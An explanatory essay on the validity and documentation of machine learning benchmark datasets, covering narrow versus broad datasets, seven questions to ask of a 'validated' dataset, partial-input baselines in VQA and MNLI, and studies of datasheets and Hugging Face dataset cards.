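A narrow dataset with an accurate name is often more useful than a broad one, because its score is easier to interpret. Suppose a system scores 90% on a dataset that is three-quarters portraits and one-quarter street scenes. It might get 90% of each right, or all of the portraits and only 60% of the street scenes. Someone who needs descriptions of streets would learn more from a dataset called "street scene description". *The Benchmarking Epistemology* notes that researchers originally developed benchmarks like these to measure performance on concrete problems instead of making broad claims about intelligence. The more abstract the claim, the more conditions have to hold before a score supports it.

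Narrow datasets can also be cheaper to make well. Bean and colleagues note that a small, carefully sampled dataset can support stronger conclusions than a large one.

However, a collection of narrow datasets covers only the parts of a task that somebody thought to build a dataset for. Bowman and Dahl similarly note that experts who write examples tend to concentrate on phenomena that researchers already study. This helps in a diagnostic set that looks for one kind of failure, but is counterproductive in a benchmark meant to guide a whole field. Averaging the narrow scores into one number also requires choosing weights, and that again means deciding what the target distribution is. Narrow datasets are therefore the better choice for people with a particular use in mind and for developers looking for a fault, but a poor basis for saying how well systems describe images in general.

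The giraffe dataset could be perfectly respectable with an accurate name and a scope statement like this one, in which the details are invented:

> **Giraffe Photograph Description** tests whether a system can describe a photograph of one or more giraffes in a single English sentence. It contains 1,000 photographs, 700 from zoos in Europe and North America and 300 from reserves in Kenya. It has no night scenes or photographs without a giraffe. Two annotators checked every sentence, but nobody has compared this mix of photographs with the ones people want described. Scores are not evidence of how well a system describes other animals or images in general.

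The name matters most because it is often the only part other people repeat. Readers learn from the fourth sentence that the makers verified the dataset but did not validate it.

### What to ask of a "validated" dataset

When a paper describes its dataset as validated, a reader can ask seven questions.

| Question | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|
| Which task? | A description that settles what counts as an instance and which outputs are acceptable |
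| Which target distribution? | A share for each kind of instance, and where the shares came from |
| How did the builders draw the examples? | Named sources, dates and a sampling rule |
| What did they filter out? | The number and kinds of examples that each filter removed |
| Which categories are empty? | Counts for each facet, including the zeros |
| What did a partial-input baseline score? | The score beside those for guessing and for the full input |
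| Does a second dataset agree? | The same models' scores and ranking on data that someone collected differently |

Williams and colleagues explain well how they drew their examples. They name the ten sources, nearly all with dates, report the number of pairs from each, and list what they removed, such as very short sentences, formulae and bibliographic references. The paper on GLUE, the collection of language tests that Raji and colleagues criticised, gives a weaker explanation. Its account of an informal selection is candid, but a reader can't use it to judge whether the tasks represent "general language understanding".

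VQA, a dataset of questions about photographs, has the strong answer on the partial-input baseline. The paper that introduced it reports a model's score from the question alone beside its score with the image, so readers can see how little the image added. The answer is strong because it lets readers judge the dataset, even though the result was unflattering. MNLI has the weak answer. Its paper compares three networks that read both sentences with a rule that always picks the most common label, but includes no model that reads only the second sentence. Readers learned about the shortcut a year later, when other researchers ran that test.

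### Documentation schemes and how many people use them

Several published schemes include some of the same checks. The best known is *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), a questionnaire for the makers of any dataset. It covers the data's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning and unsuitable uses. Makers have to state whether their examples are a sample of some larger set and, if so, what evidence they have that the sample is representative. These items closely match the questions about the task and how the examples were drawn and filtered. But datasheets are for training data as well as tests, and they don't require a partial-input baseline or a comparison with a second dataset.

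*Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) proposes a shorter checklist for benchmarks. Its six fields cover who produced the content, which users and settings the scores are meant to represent, who judged the answers, which spelling and date conventions the data follows, how the scoring treats valid alternatives, and what information about sources is available. The checklist doesn't cover filtering, shortcuts or second datasets, but its scoring field is a useful addition to the seven questions. When the researchers rewrote correct answers to DROP, a reading test, with a different spelling or date format, the official exact-match score fell from 100% to 33.3%. The 95% interval for the drop runs from 36 to 92 points, so its size is very uncertain.

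They also scored the documentation of 16 datasets, 11 text benchmarks and five collections of images with text. All 16 documented the origin of their content in a form that others could inspect. All also mentioned whom or what the results were for, but none did so in an inspectable form. The standard was strict, since a clear sentence about the intended users earned only one point out of two. Without something to inspect, though, nobody can compare the examples with the target.

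For medical benchmarks, *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) proposes "BenchmarkCards" for recording what a benchmark does not capture. One entry records whether the benchmark treats the model's output as the final decision, which matters to a hospital where a doctor would review it. *Auto-BenchmarkCard* (2025) describes software that drafts benchmark documentation from the paper, the data repository and a catalogue entry, and then checks the draft against them. The software should save work, but it can't supply a target distribution that the builders never wrote down.

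A dataset card is a simpler form of documentation used on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found no card for 71.52% of 6,758 datasets there. Of the cards that existed, 68% had some content in the description, but only 17% had any in the section on how the makers created the data and 9% in the section on considerations for its use. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) found that 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had cards with every suggested section, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) checked 100 popular datasets on four sites and found plenty of information about how to use the data but very little about how it was created.

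These studies measure whether makers filled in the sections, not whether the content is true or whether anyone read it. There is less evidence on full datasheets. *Datasheets for Datasets* reports early use by academics and trials at Microsoft, Google and IBM, and warns that the work always takes time. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) comes closest to measuring validation itself. It applied a checklist to 56 medical benchmarks and found a compelling analysis of content validity in 30 and realistic clinical scenarios in 21.
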